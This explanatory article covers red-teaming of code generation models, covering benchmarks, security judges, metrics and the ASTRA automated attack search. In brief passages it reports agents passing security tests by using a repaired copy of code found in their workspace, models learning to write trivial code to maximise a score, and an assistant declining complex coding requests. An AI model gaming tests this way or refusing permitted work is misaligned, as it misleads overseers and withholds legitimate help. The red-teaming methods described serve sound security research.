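# Red-teaming code generation models: how coding context, bug type and task type affect the security of generated code

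## What makes generated code unsafe, and what red-teaming tests

Code generation models are large language models, trained on text and source code, that write programs from instructions in ordinary language. Programmers use them for anything from finishing a single line to building a whole application. The resulting programs often do what the user asked but still contain flaws that an attacker can exploit. Red-teaming a model means searching for requests that make it fail. Even an ordinary request can lead to insecure code, and whether it does may depend on the setting the program is meant for, the kind of flaw that could arise, and whether the model has to write new code or change existing code.

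### From a request to a program

According to Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, current coding tools combine the user's request with source files, project settings, error messages and any standing instructions into a block of text for the model. A project's files often exceed what the model can read at once, so the tool searches for the parts that seem relevant and leaves out the rest. The model then generates code to fit that text. With an autocomplete tool, the programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion. A coding agent, meaning a model that can read and edit a repository (a project's collection of files) and run commands by itself, also runs the program and its tests. Any error messages are added to the model's input, and the agent revises its work.

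This loop removes errors that show up when the program runs, but an insecure program usually runs without errors. A functional test checks whether an input produces the expected result, and the people who write such tests mostly choose inputs that a legitimate user would supply, rather than ones an attacker would choose. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside the importer's own folder, a problem that no test with an ordinary archive would reveal.

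Even recent agents often write code that works but is insecure. Wu and colleagues gave six recent agents 450 tasks derived from 150 real vulnerabilities, with specifications that described only what the code should do. The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and the security tests on 25.1%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites similar gaps on other benchmarks. Attacks succeeded against about half of the functionally correct programs in BaxBench, a set of web-server tasks. Leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a set of feature requests for existing projects.

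None of these figures estimates how much everyday generated code is vulnerable. Each benchmark concentrates on places where a security mistake is possible, and Wu and colleagues favoured scenarios with large repositories and extensive fixes. The figures also have different denominators, since BaxBench's half is a share of correct programs and SusVibes' four in ten is a share of all tasks. The three results do show that passing a functional test is weak evidence of security.

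### Vulnerabilities and the path of untrusted input

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do harm, such as leaking data or running an attacker's commands. Researchers usually classify flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a command to a database. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number denotes a type of flaw, whereas a CVE identifier denotes one publicly known flaw in one product. The entry defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability "under certain circumstances", a qualification that matters because a line of code can be dangerous in one program and harmless in another.

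Whether code is unsafe often depends on whether it receives untrusted input, which is data from someone who may want to attack the program. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes four points in the path of such data. In a shop's search page with an SQL injection flaw, the program reads the search term at the interaction point. At the crossover point it should make the term safe, but the check is faulty. At the trigger point it inserts the term into a query and sends the query to the database, which runs it at the activation point. The query arrives as a single string, and nothing in it separates the programmer's text from the visitor's. A visitor who types the right punctuation can therefore end the intended query early and add their own instructions.

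Validation checks, before the program uses an input, that it has the properties the later code relies on. Other defences convert the input into a harmless form. MITRE calls all of these defences "neutralization", and its glossary gives an example of a check that is present but fails. A programmer wants a telephone number to contain only digits, but tests whether it contains a digit anywhere. The rest of the program then relies on a property the input may not have.

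### A function that opens a file

The following Python function returns the contents of a picture, given its name:

```python
import os

def read_picture(name):
    with open(os.path.join("/srv/pictures", name), "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

Suppose the owner of the pictures runs this as a script on their own computer. Typing `cat.jpg` produces that picture. A name containing `../`, which means "go up one folder", can reach a file outside the picture folder, but the owner could already open that file without the script.

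Now suppose a web server calls the same function whenever a visitor requests an address ending in `?name=cat.jpg`. The visitor chooses the name, but the file opens with the server's permissions, so a visitor who puts `../` in the name can read files that the site's owners never meant to publish. This flaw is called path traversal, or CWE-22. The consequences listed in MITRE's *CWE-22* include exposure of sensitive data and, if the program writes files instead of reading them, replacement of code that the server later runs. Joining the name to a fixed folder offers little protection. GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression* points out that Python's `join` discards the folder when the name is a full path from the root of the disk.

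A safe version works out where the name leads before it opens anything:

```python
import os

FOLDER = os.path.realpath("/srv/pictures")

def read_picture(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(FOLDER, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([FOLDER, path]) != FOLDER:
        raise ValueError("not in the picture folder")
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

The call to `realpath` resolves every `../` and any symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to files elsewhere. The next line rejects the result unless it lies inside the picture folder. This check must come after `realpath` because an unresolved path can begin with the permitted folder's name and then use `../` to leave that folder. Deleting `../` from the name is also unreliable, because one pass of deletion can leave a new `../` behind, as an example from MITRE shows.

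Small details can make a sensible defence ineffective. The version GitHub labels as good resolves the path and then checks whether it starts with `/server/static/images`. A neighbouring folder called `/server/static/images-private` would also pass, because the prefix has no trailing slash. The `commonpath` function avoids this problem by comparing whole folder names.

Path traversal of this kind is common in published software. Akhoundali, Rietveld, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, searched GitHub for one well-known way of writing a small file server in JavaScript. They ran the candidate programs in isolation, placed a marker file outside the folder each program was meant to serve, and tried to fetch it. The attack worked on 1,756 projects. Developers had argued publicly about the pattern since 2012, and some had tested it and concluded it was safe. According to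 the researchers, those tests never delivered the dangerous input because web browsers and the command-line tool curl normally remove `../` from an address before sending it. An attacker can use a program that sends the address unchanged.

Older chatbots, including GPT-3.5, showed the same pattern. When Akhoundali and colleagues asked them for a simple file server without mentioning security, 76 of the 80 resulting programs were open to the attack. On the path and file tasks of Wu and colleagues, the six newer agents together produced working and secure code in 24.3% of attempts. The flaw has clearly not disappeared, but the two results don't establish a trend because the newer tasks involve real projects and far more code than a simple file server.

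### One function, three factors

The picture function can also introduce the three factors that *ASTRA* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses as dimensions for generating test requests.

Coding context is what a request states or implies about who uses the program, where its input comes from, and what code surrounds it. Moving a function from a private script to a web server changes only its context. But a private script can also receive untrusted input, for example if it takes its file names from a downloaded list. Some maintainers declined a fix from Akhoundali and colleagues, saying that their server was only for development or testing. The researchers replied that an attacker on the network could still reach such a server while it was running.

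Bug type is the class of flaw a request could lead to, grouped by how the flaw works. The web version of `read_picture` can have several types. In 484 of the 1,756 vulnerable projects, a request for an endless file crashed the server because the code loads the whole file into memory before returning it. The safe version keeps visitors inside the picture folder, but a large enough picture could still exhaust the memory. It also lets any visitor read any picture, including one that another customer uploaded in private. Path checking can't prevent that, because the program needs a rule about who may see which picture, and the request may not include one.

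Task type is what the user wants done. A model asked to write the function from a description chooses its whole design. In a completion task, the line that joins the folder and the name may already be there, and the model only has to add the code that opens the file. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, so a faithful refactoring of the unsafe function preserves the flaw. A request to fix path traversal points to the missing check but gives no hint about the private pictures.

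### Two activities called red-teaming

Researchers use "red-teaming" of code models to mean two different activities. The tester may ask for malicious software, such as a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and the model fails if it complies. Or the tester may ask for something legitimate, such as a page that displays pictures, and the model fails if the code is vulnerable. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction between inherently unsafe inputs and benign inputs that a model mishandles.

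The remedies also differ. A model should refuse a request for malicious software, but one that refused to write file servers would be useless. The person who asks for a picture page is also a potential victim of the flaw, and may not know there was a security decision to make. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SusVibes, therefore builds its requests around features that human developers once implemented insecurely and later repaired. The requests describe the feature and leave out the security concern, as a typical user would. Coding context, bug type and task type matter mainly for ordinary requests like these, and red-teaming here means searching for the ones that yield vulnerable code.

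### A change in the model or a change in the standard

The picture function also shows why the three factors are hard to measure. The unsafe version is acceptable in the owner's script but vulnerable on the web server, even though the code is identical. If a model's code is judged less secure in web settings, the model may be writing different code there, or the judge may be applying a stricter rule to the same code.

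Automated tools make this choice explicitly. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, looks for flaws by reading code without running it, and its settings determine which data it treats as untrusted. GitHub's *Code scanning is now more adaptable to your codebase* (2023) notes that one project may distrust only network requests while another also distrusts local files. According to GitHub's *workflow configuration options*, CodeQL treats remote data as untrusted by default, and users can add local sources such as command-line arguments for Java, Kotlin and C#. Changing one line of configuration can therefore make CodeQL report a vulnerability in a program where it previously reported none. GitHub's *Announcing CodeQL Community Packs* gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the Java logging library Log4j. With its default settings, CodeQL could have found the flaw by analysing a web application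 together with the library. Finding it in the library alone would have required treating the messages passed to the logging functions as untrusted.

The vulnerability rate, the share of programs judged vulnerable, can hide whether a model changes its code to suit the setting. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests for a private script and 100 for a web service. The first omits the path check 60 times in each group. The second omits it in 90 scripts and 60 web services, so it adds the check more often for the web. If a judge counts the omission as a vulnerability only on the web, both models have a vulnerability rate of 0% for scripts and 60% for web services.

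Bug type and task type can also affect how code is judged. A test may reliably detect path traversal but not a missing permission rule, which would make the model look better at permissions than it is. A repair may count as a success once the reported flaw is gone, while newly written code has to be free of other flaws too. The evidence therefore has to show whether each factor changes the model's behaviour or only the standard by which people and tools judge its code.

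Separating the two requires a comparison that holds the standard constant. Wu and colleagues come close for one aspect of task type, the amount of code requested. For each vulnerability, they built three tasks that risked the same flaw: filling in a function, writing a file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The best agent secured 25.1% of individual tasks, but no agent secured more than about 12% of the vulnerabilities in all three versions. Avoiding a flaw in one version was therefore a poor predictor of avoiding it in the others. However, each agent attempted each task only once, so some of the inconsistency may be chance variation between runs.

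## How tests decide whether generated code is secure

Studies of generated code often include more programs than experts could read. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026), for example, covers 380,800 programs from 32 models. Researchers therefore rely mostly on software to judge security, using a static analyser, a language model, an exploit test or formal verification. The choice matters because these methods can give different results for the same program.

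### Static analysers

A static analyser, such as GitHub's CodeQL or Amazon's CodeGuru, compares source code with a set of rules and reports where the code matches one. CodeQL turns the code into a database that records, among other things, how data moves through the program. It then searches the database for dangerous patterns, such as text from a web request that reaches an SQL command without passing through a known defence. Static analysers don't run the program, so they can process thousands of samples with little effort.

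Programmers can write the same mistake in many ways, which makes it difficult to detect. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CodeQL rule that looks for certain unreliable ways of checking whether a web address belongs to a trusted site, including some that use Python's `startswith` and `endswith`. The rule caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

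Measured error rates vary widely. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that SecurityEval's developers checked code from GitHub Copilot for the flaws that tasks in their early benchmark targeted. They found these flaws in 18.46% of samples with CodeQL and in 73.84% by hand. If the manual count is right, CodeQL detected at most a quarter of the flawed samples. CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta, has its own analyser, which found 79% of the vulnerabilities that people had labelled. But when Peng and colleagues checked the 1,916 vulnerable samples that come with CyberSecEval, the analyser flagged only 562, because many were fragments with syntax errors or missing dependencies.

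An analyser also doesn't check whether the code works. An empty function matches no rule, so it counts as secure. Kadam found reports of models that learned to write trivial code when trained to maximise a single automated score. In Kadam's own tests, techniques for improving security reduced the number of warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

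### A language model as judge

A language model can read a program, often together with the original request, then judge whether the code is secure and explain why. Because the model doesn't need a hand-written rule for each flaw, researchers sometimes use it where an analyser is inadequate. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave seven AI tools 81 Python requests that could lead to 12 types of flaw. The analyser CodeQL found no instances of six of these types, and it had no queries for three. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4o to look for the six, which included SQL injection and missing authentication, and to report only what it detected with high confidence. GPT-4o was also one of the seven tools being tested, so for these six types it was judging its own code as well as the other tools' code.

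Language models raise many false alarms. When AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, tested whether models could tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms, only a little over half of the cases that the models called real were real (a precision in the mid-50s). A model may recognise a suspicious pattern but overlook a defence elsewhere that makes it harmless. Precision also depends on the share of test cases that are real vulnerabilities, so this figure doesn't apply directly to a set of generated programs.

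### Exploit tests

An exploit test runs the finished program, carries out a prepared attack on it, and checks for a harmful outcome. Peng and colleagues built the benchmark CWEval around such tests, with 119 tasks in five programming languages covering 31 CWEs. The model receives the first line of a function, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use, and then writes the rest. One set of tests checks that the function works, and another attacks it.

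The attack tests can check more than a function's output. For inputs meant to make a program hang, they set a time limit. For memory errors in C, they use AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects access to memory outside the permitted area while the program runs. For SQL injection, they check whether the attack altered the data. Peng and colleagues also wrote at least two solutions to every task, one that passes all the tests and one that works but fails the attack tests. The pair confirms that a programmer can avoid the flaw and still write code that works.

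A program that fails an exploit test has a flaw, because a particular input made it reveal a file or run a command. Passing the test shows only that the program is safe against the inputs the test included. For example, a version of `read_picture` that deletes `../` once from every name would pass a test that asks for `../secret.txt`, despite the weakness described earlier. A path traversal test also doesn't check for other flaws, such as whether customers can read each other's private pictures.

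These conclusions assume that the tests are sound. *Recall not reasoning*, from the software security company Endor Labs, describes flaky or ambiguous tests in SusVibes, the benchmark of feature requests for existing projects. It also describes agents that found a repaired copy of the code in their workspace, which would let them pass without solving the security problem themselves. The SusVibes team has since released a strengthened set of tasks.

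Functional tests can count a program as broken because it is too strict, even if its security is better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gave a model explicit security requirements for tasks from BaxBench, a set of web-server tasks. The model then failed six tasks that it had passed without any mention of security. In four of them, the code was stricter than the task required. For example, one program required a password of at least eight characters, but the functional test used `pass1`.

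### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove or disprove mathematically that a program has a precisely stated property, such as "this multiplication never overflows". The verification software treats the program's input as an unknown, like x in an equation, and searches for a value that breaks the property. If it proves that no such value exists, the property holds for every input, which no exploit test can establish.

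The following line of C reserves memory for `n` whole numbers of four bytes each:

```c
int *numbers = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 4,294,967,296. If `n` is 1,073,741,825, `n` times 4 should be 4,294,967,300, but the computer stores 4. The program then has room for only one number and may try to write more than a billion. Verification software can find this value of `n` without trying every possible value.

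A proof can report a flaw that nobody can exploit if it ignores the computer the code runs on or the rest of the program. On a typical 64-bit computer, C does this multiplication in 64 bits, so the same `n` causes no overflow. The rest of the program may also never allow `n` to become so large. Formal verification also misses flaws that don't violate a stated property, such as a missing rule about who may see which picture.

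Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study that used formal verification to check 331,000 C programs from nine models and found at least 62.07% vulnerable. Static analysers can miss such flaws. CodeQL flagged none of the 90 that Blain and Noiseux (2026) had formally proved in *Broken by Default*.

### Three ways to count the results

Researchers can summarise a judge's verdicts in several ways. The vulnerability rate is the share of generated programs judged to contain a vulnerability. The correct-and-secure rate is the share of all attempts that pass both the functional and the security tests. The attack success rate is the share of red-team conversations that end in an answer judged unsafe.

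Refusals and broken programs affect these rates differently. In the invented example below, two models each receive 100 ordinary requests, each in a separate conversation. For simplicity, the broken programs contain no vulnerabilities.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 40 | 0 |
| Broken | 12 | 10 |
| Working but vulnerable | 18 | 25 |
| Working and secure | 30 | 65 |
| **Vulnerability rate** | 18 of 60 = 30% | 25 of 100 = 25% |
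| **Correct-and-secure rate** | 30 of 100 = 30% | 65 of 100 = 65% |
| **Attack success rate** | 18 of 100 = 18% | 25 of 100 = 25% |

Model B has the better vulnerability rate and correct-and-secure rate, but Model A has the better attack success rate because a refusal never counts as an unsafe answer. If Model A had answered the 40 requests it refused with broken but harmless programs, its vulnerability rate would have fallen to 18 of 100, lower than Model B's, even though it had produced no more useful programs.

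Peng and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they tested SafeCoder, a method of training models to write secure code. Earlier tests had measured security and functionality on separate tasks, and had shown a large security gain with no loss of functionality. On CWEval, SafeCoder training cut the share of attempts that worked but were insecure from 17.0% to 8.0%, but it also cut the share that were both correct and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. The insecure share of working programs fell only from 55% to 52%, so the drop in insecure code came mostly from the model writing fewer working programs.

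*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 alone and inside OpenHands, a framework that turns a model into a coding agent. On single requests, OpenHands raised the share of attempts that were correct and secure from 51.4% to 52.5% and the share that were correct but insecure from 10.9% to 18.0%, so most of the additional correct programs were insecure.

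Some studies allow several attempts per task. CWEval's func-sec@k measures the probability that at least one of k attempts is both working and secure. If b of n sampled programs are both, the probability for that task is 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. If 10 of 100 programs are working and secure, func-sec@1 is 10% and func-sec@10 is 67%. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the ten programs is secure.

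Santos de Moura and colleagues reran CWEval in 2026 and measured the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that both worked and were secure. Among the newest flagship models, the gap on a single attempt ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's gap had hardly changed since Gemini 1.5 Pro, because the share of programs that worked had risen from 69% to 94% and the share that were also secure had risen by about as much. But the insecure share of working programs had fallen from about 45% to 30%.

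### Kabanov's study of four recent models

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report published a study of four models: Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It covered 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks, CyberSecEval for short pieces of code and SusVibes for changes to real projects. Checkmarx, which sells software security testing, initiated and funded the work. According to *Capability Without Security*, Checkmarx's page for the report, The Weather Report kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions.

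*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83% to 95% of tasks correctly, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of their answers were both correct and free of the targeted flaw. Checkmarx's *The Next Model Won't Fix This* attributes these results to the repository tasks, which come from SusVibes.

Lagonsin describes the 24% to 36% as a share of all answers, but Checkmarx's page for the report describes it as a share of the working code. If Checkmarx is right, the correct-and-secure rate would be between 20% and 34%, so the gap is large either way.

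Kabanov also tested several ways to narrow the gap. A general instruction to follow security best practice raised the rate by 1 to 8 percentage points on the repository tasks. Asking for more reasoning didn't improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Requiring the model to first write an analysis of who might attack the program and how (a threat model) raised the rate to 43–49%. Adding a security review after the coding step raised it further, to 47–56%. These steps made the work four to five times as expensive. In several cases, the model's plan included the right defence but its code left it out.

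Checkmarx has a commercial interest in evidence that generated code needs security testing, but other researchers have found similar gaps, including Wu and colleagues on a different set of tasks. SusVibes found an even lower rate with older models. Zhao reported that the agent with the most correct solutions solved 57% of tasks, but only 11.8% securely. Kabanov's figures cover only the flaw each task targeted, so some programs that passed may contain other vulnerabilities.

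### How the judge can create an apparent effect

Differences in what a judge can detect may look like differences in what a model writes. Suppose a model makes path traversal errors in 40 of 100 programs and omits a permission check in 40 of another 100. If the judge detects 90% of the path errors and 10% of the missing checks, the reported vulnerability rates will be 36% and 4%. The model would appear nine times more likely to make path errors, although it made both mistakes equally often. Using a different judge for each flaw doesn't solve the problem. In the study by Morkonda and colleagues, a difference between SQL injection and path traversal could come from the model or from the judges, because GPT-4o judged one flaw and CodeQL the other.

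Coding context can skew the results of a judge that has no information about who supplies the input. One request in that study described a web page that opens a picture named in the address, like the web version of `read_picture`. Google's Gemini wrote code that took the name directly from the web request and opened the file, and CodeQL flagged it. If the same file-opening code were in a standalone function like `read_picture`, CodeQL would normally have no web request to trace and would report nothing. Comparing web pages with standalone functions could therefore show a large effect of context even if the model opened the file in the same unsafe way every time. Formal verification that allows the input to take any value would flag both versions. A language model might guess the setting from the request, but Peng and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks were sometimes vague about whether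 a value came from a user. CWEval's tasks either make this clear or involve an operation that is risky by nature.

Task type affects what the judge has to assess. A completion task may produce a fragment that an analyser can't process, which then appears secure. *SoK* (2026), an overview of research on secure code generation, notes that when models are asked for whole applications, many of the results fail to run before anyone can test their security. These failures lower the correct-and-secure rate for large tasks, even if models are no worse at security on those tasks. Counting only the applications that run avoids this, but those may be the simpler ones.

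The wording of the tasks can have a similar effect. Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, found that many of the code samples CyberSecEval gives models to complete contained comments about insecure practices. Removing the comments raised the models' scores by 12.2% to 22.2%. On that benchmark, comparing code completion with writing code from a description would partly measure the effect of those comments.

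## How red teams divide up coding requests

Programmers can ask for code in too many ways to test them all, so a tester has to choose which differences between requests to test. At first, researchers chose by hand, for a single tool and a few dozen tasks. Later red teams left much of the choice to software that generates requests, records which ones lead to insecure code, and then focuses on requests similar to those.

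### An early study of GitHub Copilot

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested ways to continue code a programmer had begun. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each with an obvious continuation that could introduce a particular flaw. Copilot offered up to 25 continuations per program. After the researchers removed duplicates and code that wouldn't compile, 1,689 programs remained. They checked each one for the targeted flaw, using CodeQL where it could detect the flaw and reading the code themselves otherwise.

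About 41% of the programs were vulnerable. Copilot's first-ranked suggestion, which a novice is perhaps most likely to accept, was vulnerable in 39% of tasks. The researchers didn't test whether the code worked, so these figures aren't comparable with the correct-and-secure rates of later benchmarks.

The tasks formed three groups, each of which varied something different:

| What varied | Tasks | Programs | Vulnerable |
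|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of flaw (18 CWEs, in Python and C) | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| The wording and surrounding code (SQL injection only) | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| The domain (hardware designs in the language Verilog) | 18 | 198 | 28% |

For the first group, the researchers wrote three tasks for each weakness they could test from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous. They left out seven, mostly because CodeQL couldn't detect them or because they depended on more than one file. One of the seven was missing authorization, which can let any visitor see a customer's private pictures.

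The vulnerability rate was 19% for cross-site scripting, in which a web page includes a visitor's text without making it harmless, and 60% for path traversal. But the three path traversal tasks gave very different results. Copilot's code was vulnerable in 17 of 18 programs that opened a file in C, all 7 that unpacked an archive in Python, and 5 of 23 that served an image from a Python web application. The 60% average could therefore have been quite different with other tasks.

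The SQL injection tasks in this group also provide early but ambiguous evidence about coding context. Pearce and colleagues reported that Copilot did worst on a standalone function, and suggested that programmers build queries more carefully in code that clearly handles web requests. However, Copilot did worst on that function only when counting its first-ranked suggestions. Across all suggestions, the standalone function had the lowest share of vulnerable code, with 12 of 25 suggestions vulnerable, compared with 8 of 12 and 13 of 20 for the two web tasks.

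The tasks in the second group all tested for the same flaw, SQL injection. Copilot had to complete a function that removes an email address from a database of subscriptions, and the researchers changed one detail of the file in each version. In the original version, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. When the researchers added another database function, 0 of 18 suggestions were vulnerable if that function was secure and 17 of 18 if it was insecure.

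Changes that should not have affected the program had smaller effects. Rewording the comment describing the function gave 10 vulnerable suggestions out of 25, and adding a note claiming that someone had fixed an SQL injection flaw gave 12 out of 25. The researchers warned that they might have too few suggestions per task to draw statistical conclusions. Differences of this size could easily be chance, though the contrast between none and 17 of 18 is much harder to explain that way.

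The lower rate for hardware designs doesn't show that Copilot was safer in Verilog, because the researchers tested for six different flaws there and judged all of them by hand. Copilot also produced only 198 usable Verilog programs out of a possible 450.

All 89 tasks were code completions, so the study can't show how task type affects security. It also varied the surrounding code for only one flaw. An insecure neighbouring function might matter less for path traversal than for SQL injection, and finding out would require testing different combinations of surrounding code and flaw.

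### A contest that rewarded variety

Ten coding contexts, ten bug types and five task types make 500 combinations, and each could take many forms. An Amazon competition gave several university teams a reason to automate the search through them.

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which five teams built automated attackers and five built coding assistants from the same 8-billion-parameter Amazon model. In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations with every assistant, sending up to five messages in each. If the assistant wrote Python code, CodeGuru analysed it, and a flaw of medium or higher severity counted as a successful attack. The contest also covered requests for help with cyberattacks, which human experts judged.

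Amazon scaled down an attacker's score if its successful conversations resembled one another, so a team couldn't win by repeating one good request. Each attacker had only 200 conversations in which to make many different requests that worked. Amazon also penalised assistants that became less useful, since an assistant that refused everything would otherwise have had a perfect defence. The Purdue University team, whose system was ASTRA, won the attacking track (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

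### ASTRA's dimensions

Xu and colleagues treat a coding request as a combination of attributes, one from each of several dimensions. They define six dimensions for secure code generation and describe four of them: coding context, bug type, task type and programming-language features.

Xu and colleagues included coding context because the developer of a command-line tool can reasonably assume that its user means no harm, whereas the developer of a web application can't. They were unsure whether models had learned this difference.

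They included bug type because different flaws take different knowledge to avoid. Avoiding a numeric error, such as an overflow, requires knowledge of how computers store numbers. Other errors come from misunderstanding a particular library or online service.

The team argued that task type matters because it changes what the model attends to. Writing secure code from a description requires good practice throughout the program, while repairing a known bug directs attention to the faulty lines and away from the rest. The team had also noticed that a model able to write secure code from a description could miss a vulnerability when refactoring.

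Programming-language features are ways of writing a program that can make its behaviour hard to follow. Instead of passing directly from one line to the next, as in simple code, data may travel through a global variable, which any function can change, or acquire a second name. A safety check may also log an error but let the program continue. Xu and colleagues argue that language models handle sequential text better than code with many indirect connections like these.

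One of their examples combines several of these attributes. A web server reads a visitor's name from a request, stores it in a record, and then copies it into a variable called `trusted_name`. The model has to complete the code with a database query about that person. The bug type is SQL injection, the context is a web server, the task is completion, and the language feature is the second name for the same data. Copying the text does not make it safe. CodeGuru reported the missing defence, but some language models classified the code as safe, which the researchers attribute to the word "trusted" in the variable's name.

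The ASTRA team drew on its own experience to choose dimensions likely to expose failures. The choice is therefore an informed guess about which dimensions matter, and the results still have to confirm it. The dimensions also aren't fully independent. For instance, SQL injection can't occur in a program without a database, so ASTRA has to set aside combinations that make no sense.

### From 3,000 requests to boundary cases

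Each dimension is a hierarchy that runs from broad classes to specific cases. The CWE catalogue has almost a thousand entries, too many to test one by one, so Xu and colleagues grouped them into four broad classes. They assumed that a model that mishandles one flaw will probably mishandle similar ones. For example, if a model writes code that puts a visitor's text into a web page unchecked, ASTRA will also try requests in which such text could reach an operating-system command.

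The researchers built the upper levels by hand because language models produced too many or too few categories and sometimes missed important ones. They used a language model to fill in the lowest level, which has to cover details such as the functions of different web frameworks. Asking for a long list produced repetition. In one trial on a different subject, the safety problems of an email assistant, a small model listed about 30 distinct problems. When the researchers' software made it first list about 20 aspects of the subject and then work through each, it listed about 260.

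ASTRA's search begins with 3,000 requests spread evenly across the hierarchies. A language model writes each request to fit the chosen attributes, and a panel of judges then assesses it. The panel includes static analysers, strong general-purpose language models, and models that the team had trained to resist attacks. A request's risk score is the share of judges that find a problem, so a request flagged by three of four judges would score 75%.

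ASTRA passes these scores up each hierarchy. Suppose three requests involving path traversal score 75%, 50% and 25%. With simple averaging, path traversal would score 50%, and the three results would also count towards the broader class above it. Results from a few requests can therefore help guide the search among many others that ASTRA hasn't tried.

Later rounds favour the riskier classes but keep testing the rest. For each class, ASTRA counts how many requests exposed a flaw and how many failed to. It then draws a random number from a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on those two counts, and chooses the class with the highest number. For a class with 8 successes and 2 failures, the numbers average 0.8 and mostly fall near it. For a class with one success and one failure, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so it is still chosen over the first class about one time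 in five. ASTRA also picks a fixed share of requests entirely at random.

ASTRA starts testing a new model with requests on which the judges disagree, such as the `trusted_name` query. Xu and colleagues call these boundary cases. ASTRA then updates the scores according to the model's answers. If the model writes code that carelessly deletes log files when a disk is full, for example, ASTRA moves on to related requests, such as clearing a cache.

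Boundary cases are a sensible place to look for mistakes, since a model might also write a flaw that some judges miss. But judges can disagree either because CodeGuru flags a real flaw that the language models overlooked or because it raises a false alarm. A contest scored by CodeGuru would count both as successful attacks, so a search for disagreement may collect a disproportionate number of doubtful cases.

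### How well the search worked

Xu and colleagues report an overall attack success rate above 50% on secure code generation against the contest's defended assistants. They also report that ASTRA found 11% to 66% more issues than earlier techniques, but that range covers the contest's cyberattack requests as well as vulnerable code.

The team compared ASTRA with its entry in the previous tournament, which chose among categories of request that the researchers had devised by hand. ASTRA did better mainly against the two strongest assistants. The success rate stayed the same against a third assistant because it consistently declined complex coding requests. The rate fell by about 20% against a fourth, and after reading the conversations, the researchers attributed this drop mainly to their own judge.

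This judge was a small language model that the team had trained to imitate CodeGuru, because running the full panel after every answer would have been too slow. ASTRA uses the judge's verdicts to choose what to try next, so a wrong verdict can misdirect the search. By CodeGuru's standard, 90% of the programs the judge flagged were vulnerable when the code came from a model protected by a filter, but only 20% were when it came from a model trained to reason through safety rules before answering. Xu and colleagues explain that the second model made subtle corrections, which left safe and unsafe programs looking similar. Some of the drop may also reflect the smaller number of vulnerable programs to find.

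A simulation based on tournament data suggests that dividing requests into hierarchies mainly saves time. The researchers compared ASTRA's search with a simpler method that also learns from success but doesn't use the hierarchies. ASTRA found weak points sooner with 100 to 300 conversations, but with more conversations, both methods settled on the same vulnerable kinds of request and achieved similar success rates.

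Xu and colleagues later evaluated nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and report a success rate of 70.46% on secure code generation. ASTRA's approach therefore wasn't limited to the small models in the contest, though both larger models are now more than a year old.

### Risky combinations and separate effects

Xu and colleagues name three areas in which models failed especially often. The one that most clearly combines a bug type with a coding context involves requests that risked improper input validation and also described a complex setting, such as a company's web server with several functions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 frequently wrote vulnerable code for these requests, and the researchers suggest that the models made unsafe assumptions about the input. In another area, data passed through global variables, and filters that judge a program by its local features failed.

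The third involved Amazon's cloud services, which return long lists one page at a time. Models often wrote code that read only the first page, especially when the program assembled its calls to the service while running. This bug is a vulnerability only in some programs, such as a security check that misses the accounts on later pages. An attack success rate that includes such bugs therefore counts more than exploitable flaws.

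The paper describes these areas but gives no failure rates for them or for comparable requests. Suppose models write vulnerable code for 60% of requests that combine input validation with a complex company server. If the rate for input validation in a small script is 58%, the server setting makes almost no difference. If it is 20%, the setting seems to matter, but it may also make every other flaw more common, in which case the combination isn't special. Distinguishing these possibilities requires four rates, for input validation flaws and for other flaws in each setting.

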